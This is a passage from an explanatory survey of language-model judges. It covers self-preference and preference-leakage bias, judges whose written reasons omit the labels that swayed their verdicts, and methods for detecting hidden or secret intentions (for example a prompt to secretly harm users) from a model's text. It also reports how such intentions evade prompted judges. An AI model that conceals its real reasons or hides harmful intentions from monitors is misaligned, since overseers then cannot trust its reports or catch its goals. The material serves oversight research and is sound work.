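| Yi 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The usual bias score mostly reflects answer quality. It makes the Qwen judge look very biased and the Yi judge look neutral, largely because Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest. Comparing different judges on the same family's answers gives both Qwen and Yi a bias of 8 points.

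Awuni and colleagues also checked the result against human labels. Two researchers agreed on the verdict for 266 of 400 pairs, and accounting for their verdicts did not reduce the estimated bias. The true bias may be larger than the table shows, because more than half of the verdicts changed when the answers swapped places, and counting those pairs as ties hides any real preference in them.

Familiarity may explain much of the bias. On average, the judges gave each token of text from their own family about twice the probability of tokens from other families. Controlling for this difference cut the estimated effect by 61%. This is a correlation, though, and text to which a judge assigns high probability may also have other features that it favours.

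The choice of pairs also matters. Soumik's study of five judges began with 50 pairs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had answered the same question. These pairs can't show whether GPT-4o or Llama favours its own text, so Soumik added a round-robin test of 100 pairs, with 25 for each pairing of Llama or GPT-4o with Gemini or Claude. This let every judge compare an answer from its own family with a rival's. On the original 50 pairs, the judges' preferences did not consistently follow family lines. Each judge's round-robin scores are only in the paper's data files, and they would be hard to interpret alone, because the models wrote their answers independently and one answer may have been better. Comparing all five judges' verdicts on each pair would largely solve this problem.

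Judges that read images show a similar pattern. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 models write captions for 4,500 images and then score all 54,000 captions, both with and without human captions for reference. After the researchers adjusted for how generous each judge was, all 12 judges scored their own captions above the 12-judge average for those captions in both settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave full marks to its own caption about beehives and a beekeeper, although the photo showed wood and no beekeeper.

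The size of this bias is harder to tell, because the self-preference score measures how much a judge stands out from the others, not how many extra marks it gives itself. InternVL2.5-8B had the highest score, at 3.02 standard deviations above average. With 12 judges, the highest possible score is about 3.3, and a judge could reach it with a tiny difference in marks if the other 11 agreed exactly. Koyama and colleagues also found that models built on Qwen tended to favour one another. A weighted combination of five judges showed much less preference for any one model and agreed with human ratings about as well as GPT-4o did.

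### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model that learned from the judge's own text. Developers often use a strong model to write training answers for a smaller one, and then to judge the smaller model's answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether this inflates the smaller model's score.

The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the base model Mistral-7B on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen-2.5-14B. They compared the fine-tuned models in pairs on the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmarks, using the three models that had written the training answers as judges.

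Suppose the GPT-4o judge says that its student beats Gemini's student 60% of the time, and the Gemini judge says that GPT-4o's student wins 40% of the time. The average is 50%, and the GPT-4o judge's figure is 20% above it. The Gemini judge is equally generous to its own student, so the preference leakage score is 20%. In general, for judges A and B:

score = ½ × [(a − m) / m + (b − n) / n]

Here *a* is the win rate that judge A gives its own student, and *m* is the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. *b* and *n* are the corresponding figures for judge B and its student. When the students are evenly matched, the score equals the gap between the two judges in percentage points.

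With Mistral students, the average score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. Results with Qwen students were similar. All the large scores come from pairs that include Gemini, so the effect may depend on how much the two judges' preferences differ. If GPT-4o and Llama favour the same style, comparing them cannot reveal it.

Li and colleagues then varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers, using the GPT-4o and Gemini pair with Mistral student models.

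| Relation between judge and writer | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers, same prompts reused | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, similar version | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, older version | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

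In the second and third rows, the judge's text reached the final student through another student, and the effect hardly weakened. A developer who avoids training on the judge's answers may therefore still have the problem if an earlier model in the chain learned from them. Using an older judge from the same family nearly removed the effect, though the researchers tested only one such set of judges. Mixing in training answers from people or other models reduced the score roughly in proportion to the amount added, with no safe threshold.

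### Favouring an author the judge cannot identify

None of these judges knew which model had trained the student, and they could not work it out when asked. They identified their own student's text with 41% to 53% accuracy when given one answer and 30% to 52% when given two, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers then trained a small classifier called BERT on labelled examples, and it identified which of the three students had written a text 82.4% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. BERT had an advantage because the judges received no such training, but its accuracy shows that the text contained traces of its origin.

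Some of these traces were in the style of the answers. In a later test with Gemini 2.0 as the judge, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers while keeping their meaning. Changing the style cut the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini students from 17.5% to 9.0%, and changing the format cut it to 9.8%. For the Llama and Gemini students, either change cut the score only from 18.8% to about 14.5%.

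The simplest explanation is that the judge favours features that are more common in text from related models, which doesn't require it to identify the author. Consistent with this, Ansari and colleagues found in the medical study that revealing the authors' names slightly weakened self-preference, by 0.094 places. Hiding names is therefore not enough to make a judge impartial, and authorship may influence a judge's verdicts even when the judge fails to name the author. The influence appears only across many comparisons, however, so a gap of 24 points between two judges' win rates would not reveal who wrote a particular answer.

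Telling the judge about the problem didn't help either. On pairs with human labels, GPT-4 wrongly chose a related student's answer more often than it wrongly rejected one. The gap was 17.8 points with an ordinary prompt and 18.3 with a prompt meant to reduce the bias. Adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3.

### When the reasons leave out the cause

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge's written reasons reveal such influences. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories. After each pair, they added two sentences with false information about who wrote each response or when. For example, they labeled one response as "written recently (in 2025)" and the other as written in 1950. Other labels described the author as a person or a language model, educated or uneducated,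 old or young, male or female, or Black or White. The judge had to choose a response and briefly explain why it was better. The researchers then swapped the labels and asked the judge again.

Here is the calculation for ten invented pairs of stories. Each pair produces two verdicts and two explanations.

| Choice when story 1 is "new" | Choice when story 2 is "new" | Pairs | Explanations that mention the date |
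|---|---|---|---|
| Story 1 | Story 1 | 4 | 0 of 8 |
| Story 2 | Story 2 | 2 | 0 of 4 |
| Story 1 | Story 2 | 3 | 1 of 6 |
| Story 2 | Story 1 | 1 | 0 of 2 |
| Total | | 10 | 1 of 20 |

The judge chooses story 1 in seven of the ten pairs when it is labelled new and in five when it is labelled old. The net shift towards new stories is therefore 70% − 50% = 20 points. Four of the ten verdicts change, so the flip rate is 40%. The net shift is lower than the flip rate because, as with position bias, changes in opposite directions cancel out. The date appears in 5% of the explanations.

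Marioriyad and colleagues define their measure as the share of verdicts that change, but their tables report the net shift, so the share that changed may be higher than the figures in the tables. The next table gives their results for stories. Each cell shows the net shift in percentage points towards the first label in the heading, followed by the share of explanations that mention the label.

| Judge | New over old | Person over language model | Educated over uneducated |
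|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71; 0% | 25; 0% | 65; 1.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29; 5% | 25; 0% | 74; 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31; 0% | 45; 1.5% | 35; 6.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14; 0% | 11; 0% | 46; 5.5% |
| GPT-4o | 16; 0% | 16; 0% | 8; 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9; 1% | 7; 0% | 19; 3% |

The date label changed at least 71 of Claude 3 Haiku's 100 verdicts, yet none of its explanations mentioned the label. Qwen3 sometimes mentioned the author's education, but in far fewer cases than the education label affected.

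We should not expect the judges to mention the label every time, because it made no difference to some verdicts. A brief explanation of why one story is better also tends to focus on the writing. Counting mentions only where the verdict changed would be more informative, and in the invented example this gives one in eight. Even so, these points cannot reasonably explain why Haiku never mentioned the label despite a 71-point shift.

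Some labels could be relevant to factual questions, since an answer from 1950 may be out of date. On those questions, Gemma mentioned the date in 46% of its explanations and Qwen in 57%, but the label still shifted their verdicts by 37 and 32 points respectively.

Conversely, some judges often mentioned a label but showed little net shift. On factual questions, Gemma mentioned the author's ethnicity in 25% of explanations and Qwen in 46%, but their net shifts were 0 and −3 points. No judge mentioned gender labels in its explanations, and these labels produced small shifts in both directions. These six judges are now fairly old, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

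### A procedure for checking a judge

The library could use the same method to find out whether its judge favours the new version of its chatbot. Staff would have the judge score each of 100 answers twice, labelled first as the new version's work and then as the old version's. Nothing else would change, so any consistent difference in the average score would come from the label. If the new version's label raised scores by more than they vary when the same prompt is repeated, staff should remove version names from everything the judge sees.

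Removing names will not help if the judge favours the new version's style. Staff can test for this with the answers they have already graded. If the judge's scores match theirs for the old version's answers but are half a point higher for the new version's, it is probably favouring something in the new version's text. Staff could then rewrite the new version's answers in a neutral style, check that the facts are unchanged and see whether the extra half-point disappears. A second judge from an unrelated company would help show whether the problem is specific to the first.

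Staff should read the judge's reasons only after this step. The library's prompt asks for a single digit. For this test, it should also ask for a one-sentence explanation after the digit, so that the explanation cannot affect the score. If the scores change with the label, the label had an effect even if no explanation mentions it. If an explanation mentions something irrelevant, such as a friendly tone, staff can test that feature next by changing it.

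## Asking a judge to identify a hidden preference from text

The library's staff can change a label and see whether their judge's score moves. An investigator who suspects that a model has a hidden preference has no such label to change and may have only text the model wrote. The obvious approach is to show the text to a judge and ask what kind of model wrote it. Researchers call a judge used this way a prompted classifier.

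### What a fair test needs

To test whether a judge can tell an owl-loving model's answers from ordinary ones, a researcher has to know which answers are which. The simplest method is to use one model and give it a system prompt about owls for only some of the answers. The model should answer the same questions with and without the prompt. If one set of answers were about exams and the other about lost wallets, the judge could separate them by topic.

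The researcher also has to remove obvious clues, such as any mention of owls. Which clues are obvious depends on the kind of text. For number lists from a model that prefers cats, the filter in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* even checked for numbers that spell cat-related words in ASCII, a standard code that gives each letter a number.

The judge then sees both candidate system prompts, labelled A and B, and replies with a letter. Each text needs a verdict in both orders to allow for position bias. Suppose the judge gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3 when the owl prompt is A. When the owl prompt is B, it gives A 0.6 and B 0.4. A gets the higher probability both times, so the letters alone don't show which prompt is the better match. But the log-probability of the owl prompt's letter minus that of the other letter is +0.85 in the first order and −0.41 in the second.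 The average is +0.22, which slightly favours the owl prompt.

Scoring only one order can distort a study's findings. An early version of Amram's paper used number lists from owl-loving and eagle-loving models as its main example of judges failing. When Amram scored both orders, the judges did about as well on those lists as the paper's proposed base-model method, so Amram replaced that example with a different one.

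One text usually contains little evidence, so the researcher adds up the scores from many. If the scores are independent and follow a bell curve with the same spread for both sources, the AUC for k texts is:

AUC for k texts = Φ(√k × Φ⁻¹(AUC for one text))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. A judge with an AUC of 0.55 on single texts would reach about 0.65 with 10 texts, 0.75 with 30 and 0.90 with 100. A judge with an AUC of exactly 0.5 on single texts would stay at 0.5 however many texts it read.

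Finally, the test needs controls. Texts from a model with no hidden preference show how often the judge reports one that isn't there. Texts from a model with a different hidden preference can show whether the judge identifies the specific preference or only notices that the model received some unusual instruction. If the judge fails, the researcher needs evidence that the texts differed at all from those written without the preference.

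### Amram's materials

Amram's study, from October 2026, includes all of these steps. Olmo 3 wrote the texts under several system prompts. Three each told it to love one thing (owls, eagles or trains), to think about it all the time and to "imbue" its answers with that love. The fourth was the prompt about secretly wanting to harm the user, and the fifth was the same except that the secret wish was to become the user's closest friend. The sixth was Olmo's default system message. The animal and train prompts encourage the model to show its preference, while the secret prompts tell it to behave normally.

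To produce prose, each version answered 300 everyday dilemmas written by a language model, such as what to do when a cashier gives $20 too much change. The dilemmas were split evenly among ten categories, including cheating, petty theft, retaliation and privacy. Every question asked for two or three sentences of plain text to keep the answers comparable, and each version answered it four times. To produce numbers, each version continued 1,000 short lists.

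Amram then filtered the prose answers in three steps. The first used a list of words to remove answers that mentioned animals, nature or trains. The list was deliberately broad, and would have removed advice to "stay on track". The second removed answers containing words such as "harm", "secret" and "revenge". In the third, Olmo 3, with no system prompt, checked the remaining answers and kept only those it judged free of anything harmful or dishonest and indistinguishable from an ordinary assistant's. The lists of numbers only had to be in the right format.

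| System prompt | Answers left out of 1,200 | Questions they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Default message only | 1,032 | 291 |
| Loves owls | 536 | 224 |
| Loves eagles | 770 | 277 |
| Loves trains | 545 | 227 |
| Secret wish to harm | 1,035 | 295 |
| Secret wish for friendship | 1,032 | 291 |

The first word list alone removed 48% of the owl-loving model's answers but only 2% of the default model's. This uneven filtering could leave the sources with answers to different questions, so Amram compared them only on questions that both still covered. In another check, Amram told the owl-loving model not to mention owls, and the same word list then removed only 2% of its answers.

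The filters may have left readable clues. The model that did the last check belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the answers, and it could only remove clues that it detected. Some differences in style remained. Words such as "love" appeared in 6.5% of the owl-lover's surviving answers, against 0.5% of the default model's, and the owl-lover also used "I" far more often.

The secret-harm answers are much harder to tell apart from ordinary ones. In one dilemma, someone had confidential information that could help solve a big problem outside work. The secretly harmful version began its reply, "It depends on the ethical guidelines at your workplace," and then recommended considering the risks and policies. The secretly friendly version advised against using the information without authorisation.

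Amram also tested whether the secret-harm prompt made the model misbehave, using twelve extra prompts that gave it an easy opportunity. In one, for example, the user promised to follow any advice about $20,000 in savings without checking it. A judge found 5.8% of the replies harmful, the same share as for the default model. So a judge that finds nothing wrong with these answers has failed to identify which instructions the model received, rather than overlooked bad advice.

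The texts did contain enough information to identify the secret intentions. When Amram gave Olmo 3 the real system prompts and calculated how probable the answers were under each one, ten answers were enough to identify every intention.

### What the judges identified

Amram tested two judges, GPT-4.1 and Olmo 3 itself. Each judge saw the two exact system prompts and one question with its answer, and had to reply with a single letter. Amram averaged the scores over both orders of the prompts and summed them over 30 texts. The table shows some of the AUCs.

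| Sources | Texts | GPT-4.1 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owls or trains | Number lists | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Owls or eagles | Number lists | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Owls or default | Prose | about 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Secret harm or default | Prose | 0.48 | 0.36 |

With 30 texts, an AUC can be well away from 0.5 by luck. Each source's prose covered fewer than 300 questions, too few for ten separate sets of 30, so the sets overlapped heavily. Amram measured the effect of luck on the base-model scores by shuffling the source labels. The middle 90% of the resulting AUCs ran from roughly 0.35 to 0.65. If a similar range applies to the judges, neither result on secret harm is clearly different from guessing, and neither is Olmo's 0.61 on the owl and train lists. GPT-4.1's 0.68 is only slightly above the range. By the formula for pooled scores, it corresponds to an AUC of about 0.53 for one list.

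Amram's base-model method, a test based on probabilities, scored 0.94 on the same secret-harm answers, far above GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's score improved somewhat, to 0.64, when it had to separate secret harm from secret friendship, but that too could be luck.

A judge can succeed when the preference affects style. On owl prose, Olmo 3 separated every set of 30 owl answers from every default set, even though the word filter had removed mentions of animals. Amram suggests that Olmo may have linked the first-person, affectionate style to the owl prompt, while GPT-4.1 did not. Olmo had written the answers, so it may have been better able to judge how such a prompt changes its own style. Its advantage did not extend to the secret prompts.

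When both candidates were enthusiasts, the two judges scored 0.85 and 0.87 on prose from the owl-lover and the train-lover, but only 0.69 and 0.53 on prose from the owl-lover and the eagle-lover. This drop is to be expected, because an affectionate tone fits an owl-lover and an eagle-lover equally well.

### When the ranking comes out backwards

The strangest result was on the number lists from the owl-loving and default models, where one judge had an AUC of 0.02 and the other 0.21. An AUC of 0.02 means that, given one list from each model, the judge gives the default model's list the higher owl score 98% of the time.

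A judge with no information could not do this. The judge's scores must depend on some real difference between the lists, but it associates that difference with the wrong prompt. Amram did not establish what the judges were responding to, but a judge might, for example, associate a love of owls with irregular numbers when the owl prompt makes the numbers more regular.

Pooling makes a mistake of this kind worse, because adding texts makes the judge's answers more consistent even when they are wrong. By the same formula, an AUC of 0.35 for one list would be enough to produce an AUC of 0.02 for 30 lists, and 0.44 would be enough to produce 0.21.

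Someone who knew that the ranking was backwards could reverse it, turning 0.02 into 0.98 and 0.21 into 0.79. But finding that out requires labelled examples, meaning lists whose source the researcher already knows. Amram had such labels and still reported the scores unreversed, because choosing the direction afterwards would have given the judges help that an investigator might not have. Reversing all the judges' scores on numbers would not work either, because the same judges correctly ranked owl lists above train lists.

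An investigator who can run the suspected model may be able to make labelled examples by giving it each candidate system prompt and collecting its lists. They could then see which source the judge scores higher. This should work well if the hidden preference also comes from a prompt. It may work less well if the preference comes from training, because a model that has learned to love owls may write different numbers from one that is told to in a prompt.

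With enough labelled examples, training a classifier may work better than correcting a judge, as BERT's success in the study of preference leakage suggests. A classifier learns from the examples which differences matter and which source each one indicates, while a judge has to guess both.

### Choosing from six candidates

An investigator can rarely narrow the possibilities to two, so Amram also gave the judges six candidate prompts: owls, trains, secret harm, secret friendship, a secret love of owls, and none. The judges scored each prose answer six times, so that every candidate appeared once under each letter. Amram added up each candidate's scores and took the candidate with the highest total as the judge's choice.

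Even with 30 answers, both judges stayed at chance (1 in 6, or 17%). They preferred the "no prompt" candidate for most individual answers (91% for GPT-4.1 and 62% for Olmo 3), which is a reasonable guess about one ordinary-looking answer. But the total over 30 answers favoured the same candidate whichever source had written them, so each judge was right for only one source in six.

An AUC can hide this kind of failure because it depends only on whether one source scores higher than another. Suppose a judge gives the owl prompt a 10% probability for owl answers and 5% for default answers. Its AUC could be perfect, yet it would choose "no prompt" every time. Amram tried to correct for this bias by estimating each candidate's average advantage on other questions and subtracting it. With 30 answers, the judges' accuracy was then only 17% and 23%, compared with 62% for the base-model method after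 the same correction. So a general reluctance to suspect a hidden prompt explains little of the failure.

### How far these results extend

All the texts came from models with about 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Amram repeated the main experiments with Qwen2.5 as the writer, and the judges were again near chance on the secret prompts in prose. They did better on some of the animal comparisons, where Qwen reached 0.76 on prose from the owl-lover and the eagle-lover. The failure on secret prompts is therefore not limited to Olmo, but a preference might be harder or easier to detect in text from a larger model.

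The preferences also came from system prompts rather than training. Amram came closer to testing a trained preference by fine-tuning copies of Olmo 3 on the filtered answers. It then collected new answers from them with no system prompt. The judges scored at most 0.54 on the secret comparisons. But the copies trained on the secretly harmful answers were no more harmful than other copies, so it is unclear whether they had the preference.

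Amram's setup may have limited the judges. They could not reason before responding, and they saw one answer at a time, so they could not detect patterns across answers, such as the owl-lover's frequent "I". Adding up 30 separate scores does not make up for this. A stronger test would show a judge the whole set of answers, let it list what they have in common, and only then ask it to choose.

GPT-4.1 is also an old judge, released in April 2025, and models have become much better at related tasks since then. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 72 models could tell if a person or an AI had supplied the ideas in a text, and which had written the words. GPT-4o (2024) got both right for 27% of documents, GPT-5.2 (2025) for 59%, and the best current models for 91%. Asking for observations before the verdict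 also helped. It raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy about the source of the ideas by more than 10 points on texts in which an AI had written up a person's ideas.

The best judges can tell which company's model wrote a text. Desai and colleagues gave stories, news articles and opinion pieces to Claude Opus 5.5, with no list of candidate companies and no samples to compare. It named the right company for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For the other eight developers, it was right at most 35% of the time.

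This is evidence that a current judge might do better than GPT-4.1 on Amram's answers, but the two tasks differ importantly. The documents in the test of human and AI writing averaged 751 words, while Amram's judges read two or three sentences. Recognising an author also seems to depend on having seen a lot of that author's writing in training. Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92% of stories by people it said it knew well, but of fewer than 2% of texts by people it said it did not know. A judge has probably seen plenty of text by Claude or GPT, but little or none by a copy of Olmo with a hidden preference for causing harm.

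Some evidence from newer models is less encouraging. Hu and colleagues showed GPT-5.4-mini example number lists and had it propose possible system prompts over many rounds. It named the right animal in none of 20 runs, though this task is harder than choosing between two candidates.

### When the traces are visible

Judges do much better when a system prompt changes the style openly. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) told Llama 3.1 70B to summarise news articles in one sentence as a pirate, a librarian or one of 20 other characters. G. then asked the same model, without a character, whether it had written each summary. On average, it gave a probability of 0.05 for the pirate's summaries, 0.89 for the librarian's and 0.85 to 0.88 for its own ordinary ones.

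The judge succeeded in the pirate case, where it noticed that something had changed the model's voice. The librarian case is more relevant to hidden preferences. The model also had a special prompt there, but its summaries were so similar to its usual ones that the judge could not tell them apart.

A judge also does better when it is told what to look for. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) tested this with ten kinds of manipulation, such as promoting a product, faking a consensus or playing on a user's emotions. Two small models wrote the replies, and half of the replies were manipulative. The paper calls these manipulations "hidden intentions", but they were openly expressed in the replies, so a careful reader could find them. The judge received either a description of the particular kind of manipulation or only a general instruction to look for manipulation.

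The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that are manipulative with the share of manipulative texts that the judge flags. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that flags everything scores 0.67 here.

| Judge | F1, told the kind | F1, not told | Clean texts flagged, not told | Manipulative texts missed, not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 19% | 20% |
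| GPT-5.4 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 10% | 27% |
| o3 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 3% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 66% | 2% |

Without a description, o3 missed half of the manipulation and Claude Opus 4 flagged two-thirds of the clean texts. GPT-5.4 was mainly more cautious than the older GPT-4.1, with fewer false alarms and more misses. Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct, because a text could contain a kind of manipulation other than the one on its label, but this cannot explain the misses. A model that gets better at recognising authors may therefore be no better at recognising motives.

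Telling a judge what to look for does not always help much. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report that a judge flagged under 6% of the samples even when it was told both the target and the mechanism of a data-poisoning attack.

Even a fairly accurate judge produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. When given a description of the manipulation, GPT-4.1 caught 88% of manipulative texts and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones. If 100 of 10,000 texts were manipulative, it would flag 88 of them and 990 clean texts, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

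An investigator who suspects a model rather than a particular text can compare how often the judge flags that model's texts with how often it flags a control model's. In this example, the judge would flag 10.8% of the suspected model's texts and 10.0% of the control's. It would take about 12,000 texts from each model for that gap to be twice its standard error. The comparison also assumes that the judge wrongly flags clean texts from both models equally often, and a slight difference in style between the models could easily produce a 0.8-point gap on its own.

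## Comparing how probable a text is under each suspected preference

A judge that reads an answer must infer what a secretly hostile or owl-loving model would have written. A language model's probabilities allow a more direct test, which compares how probable the exact answer is if the assistant has the suspected preference with how probable it is otherwise. Amram built such a test, and with enough texts it identified several preferences that the judges had missed.

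### The method step by step

The investigator first writes a one-paragraph description of the assistant for each suspected preference. The description of the owl-lover begins, "The assistant loves owls. It thinks about owls all the time". Both this description and the secret-harm one restate the assistant's hidden prompt in the third person. A neutral description says only that the assistant reads each message and replies.

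Each description goes into a plain-text transcript, because a base model continues documents rather than following instructions. The transcript opens by announcing a series of dialogues between people and an AI assistant. Next come the description, the user's question and a label showing that the assistant's reply follows. The base model doesn't write a reply. It gives the probability of each token in the real answer, and a program adds up the logarithms. The investigator does this with both descriptions and subtracts:

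Λ(x) = log P(x | A, q) − log P(x | B, q)

Here *x* is the answer, *q* is the question, and *A* and *B* are the two descriptions. Λ is the log-likelihood ratio, which is positive when the answer is more probable under A. For *k* answers, the investigator adds the ratios:

total = Λ(x₁) + Λ(x₂) + … + Λ(xₖ)

In two of Amram's dilemmas, the secretly harmful model's advice scored +0.7 for harm over friendship on the group assignment and +1.1 on confidential information. These scores add up to 1.8, so the two answers together are about six times as probable under the harm description as under the friendship description. The secretly friendly model's answers to the same questions scored −1.4 and −0.5, so together they are nearly seven times as probable under the friendship description. Amram picked answers that the test separates fairly well, and most single answers reveal less.

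### Why many weak scores add up

One answer separates secret harm from the default model with an AUC of only 0.62. If the scores from both sources follow bell curves with the same spread, their averages are 0.43 standard deviations apart.

Adding up the scores of 30 answers makes the gap between the averages 30 times as large. The random variation becomes only √30, or about 5.5, times as large, because high and low scores partly cancel out. The average totals are then about 2.4 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.95. With ten answers, the same calculation gives 0.83.

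Amram reports 0.62, 0.82 and 0.95 for 1, 10 and 30 answers. Elsewhere in the paper, the figure for 10 answers ranges from 0.80 to 0.84, and the main text gives 0.94 for 30. The close match with the calculation suggests that scores from different questions are nearly independent, as the calculation assumes.

An AUC of 0.95 still leaves many errors. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of sets from the default model, the test will catch about 76% of the secretly harmful sets. With 100 answers per set, it would catch over 99% if the scores stay independent.

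### Results and the upper limit

To measure how much evidence the texts contained, Amram also had the model that wrote them calculate the ratio, using the real system prompts. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no other score separates two sources better than the ratio of their true probabilities. That model's AUC is therefore an upper limit on any judge's AUC, apart from a small effect of filtering the texts.

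| Sources | Texts | Base model, 1 text | Base model, 30 texts | Writer, 1 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owls or trains | Number lists | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Owls or eagles | Number lists | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Owls or default | Number lists | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Owls or trains | Prose | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Owls or eagles | Prose | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Owls or default | Prose | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
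| Secret harm or default | Prose | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Secret harm or friendship | Prose | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

The base model uses only a small part of the evidence. By the pooling formula, it needs nearly 40 secret-harm answers to match what the writer gets from one. For the lists from the owl-loving and default models, it would need several hundred. Its AUC was 0.52, no better than guessing, even with 30 number lists from the two models with secret intentions.

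Given six candidate descriptions, the test chooses the one that gives the answers the highest total log-probability. It was right 50% of the time with ten answers and 56% with 30, compared with 17% for guessing. When Amram repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5 as both writer and base model, accuracy reached 70%. Amram had to leave out any description of an assistant that is just helpful, harmless and honest, because the base model scores that description highest for almost any assistant's text. An investigator therefore can't clear a model by including "a well-behaved assistant" among the candidates.

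The test also worked on copies of Olmo that were trained on the filtered answers and given no special prompt. It scored 0.94 at distinguishing secret harm from default and 0.92 at distinguishing harm from friendship. Since the copies showed no extra harmfulness, they may have learned the writing style without the preference behind it.

### Using a base model from another company

An investigator may not have the suspected model's base model. Amram therefore had Qwen models score Olmo's prose answers, and Olmo models score Qwen's. The table shows AUCs for 30 answers. The post-trained models received the exact system prompts, while the base models had only the descriptions.

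| Writer | Sources | Same family's base model | Other family's base model | Other family's post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Secret harm or default | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Qwen | Secret harm or default | 1.00 | about the same | 0.73 |
| Olmo | Secret harm or friendship | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Qwen | Secret harm or friendship | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

Amram suggests that base models resemble one another because they learn the same task from similar text, while companies differ more in how they train assistants. Base models have a clear advantage when the test compares secret harm with the default. Their advantage is less certain when it compares harm with friendship, because the figures for the other family have standard errors of 0.07 to 0.10. Across families, the test seems better at detecting a secret intention than at identifying which one it is.

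Training passes preferences between different models much less easily than between copies of the same model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, when teacher and student were the same model from the open Pythia family, 97% of students named the target animal with a higher probability than every comparison student did, typically by 35 percentage points. For the OLMo family, the figures were 86% and 9.6 points. Between the two families, only 14% of students named the target animal with a higher probability than every comparison student, typically by 2.5 points. Detecting a preference may need less shared structure between models than passing it on, since a tiny common component can add up over many texts.

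Another experiment, in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, seems to contradict the cross-family result. It steered Olmo and Qwen towards a trait by adding a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to their internal activity. Steering Olmo made it worse at predicting Qwen's number lists and had no effect on its predictions of Qwen's prose. But these were post-trained models, which also did badly in Amram's cross-family test. The experiment also measured average predictability rather than pooling many small differences to rank two sources.

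### Checking that the description matters

Two descriptions might separate two sources by accident, and pooling would then turn a meaningless difference into a high AUC. To check this, Amram scored each pair of sources with descriptions meant for other pairs. The animal descriptions barely separated secret harm from default, and they ranked secret harm and friendship in the wrong order, with AUCs of 0.31 to 0.33. The results for secret intentions in prose therefore depend on describing the right kind of intention.

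The owl-lover's prose failed this check. Descriptions of an eagle-lover or a train-lover separated it from default prose about as well as the owl description did, and even the secret-harm description did much better than chance. A perfect AUC on that comparison is therefore not evidence that the writer loves owls in particular.

Answer length does not explain the results. A longer answer has more tokens, so its ratio can be larger, but controlling for length lowered the secret-harm AUC only from 0.94 to 0.93.

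The wording of the description also matters little for owls against trains. Amram tried three rewordings, including the single sentence "The assistant's favorite animal is the owl", and the AUC for 30 texts stayed between 0.87 and 1.00. Changing the hidden prompt sometimes had a larger effect. New texts that Olmo wrote under a close rewording of the original prompt gave similar results, but the AUC fell to between 0.59 and 0.77 when the prompt mentioned only a fascination with owls or a favourite animal, without asking Olmo to show this in its answers.

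Adding an instruction not to mention the animal had mixed effects. On prose from owl-lovers and eagle-lovers, the AUC dropped from 0.82 to 0.56, so the earlier score may have depended on words or style associated with each bird. On number lists, the AUC for owls against trains fell from 0.96 to 0.60, even though no list could mention an owl anyway, while the AUC for owls against default rose from 0.70 to 0.92. The high AUC for owls against trains holds when the hidden prompt is closely reworded, but a preference for the same animal may be much harder to identify if the prompt states it more weakly or tells the model not to mention the animal.

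### When an ordinary prompt looks like a secret

A general description might let investigators avoid guessing the preference. Amram tried one that specified only that the assistant had a hidden intention, no opportunity to act on it and a habit of behaving well. Comparing each answer's probability under this description with its probability under the neutral one separated secret-harm answers from default ones as well as using the specific description did, with an AUC of 0.95.

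The general description also separated the owl-lover's answers from default ones perfectly, although the owl prompt contains no secret. When Amram compared secret-harm answers directly with owl-loving ones, the AUC was 0.01, so the owl-loving answers nearly always looked more like those of a model with a hidden intention. The general description seems mostly to detect that a model received some special prompt.

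This would cause false alarms, because many chatbots have ordinary system prompts. If the library's chatbot had instructions to be cheerful and recommend local events, a general description might flag it. The library could check by comparing the chatbot's answers with those the same model gives under a similar prompt known to be harmless.

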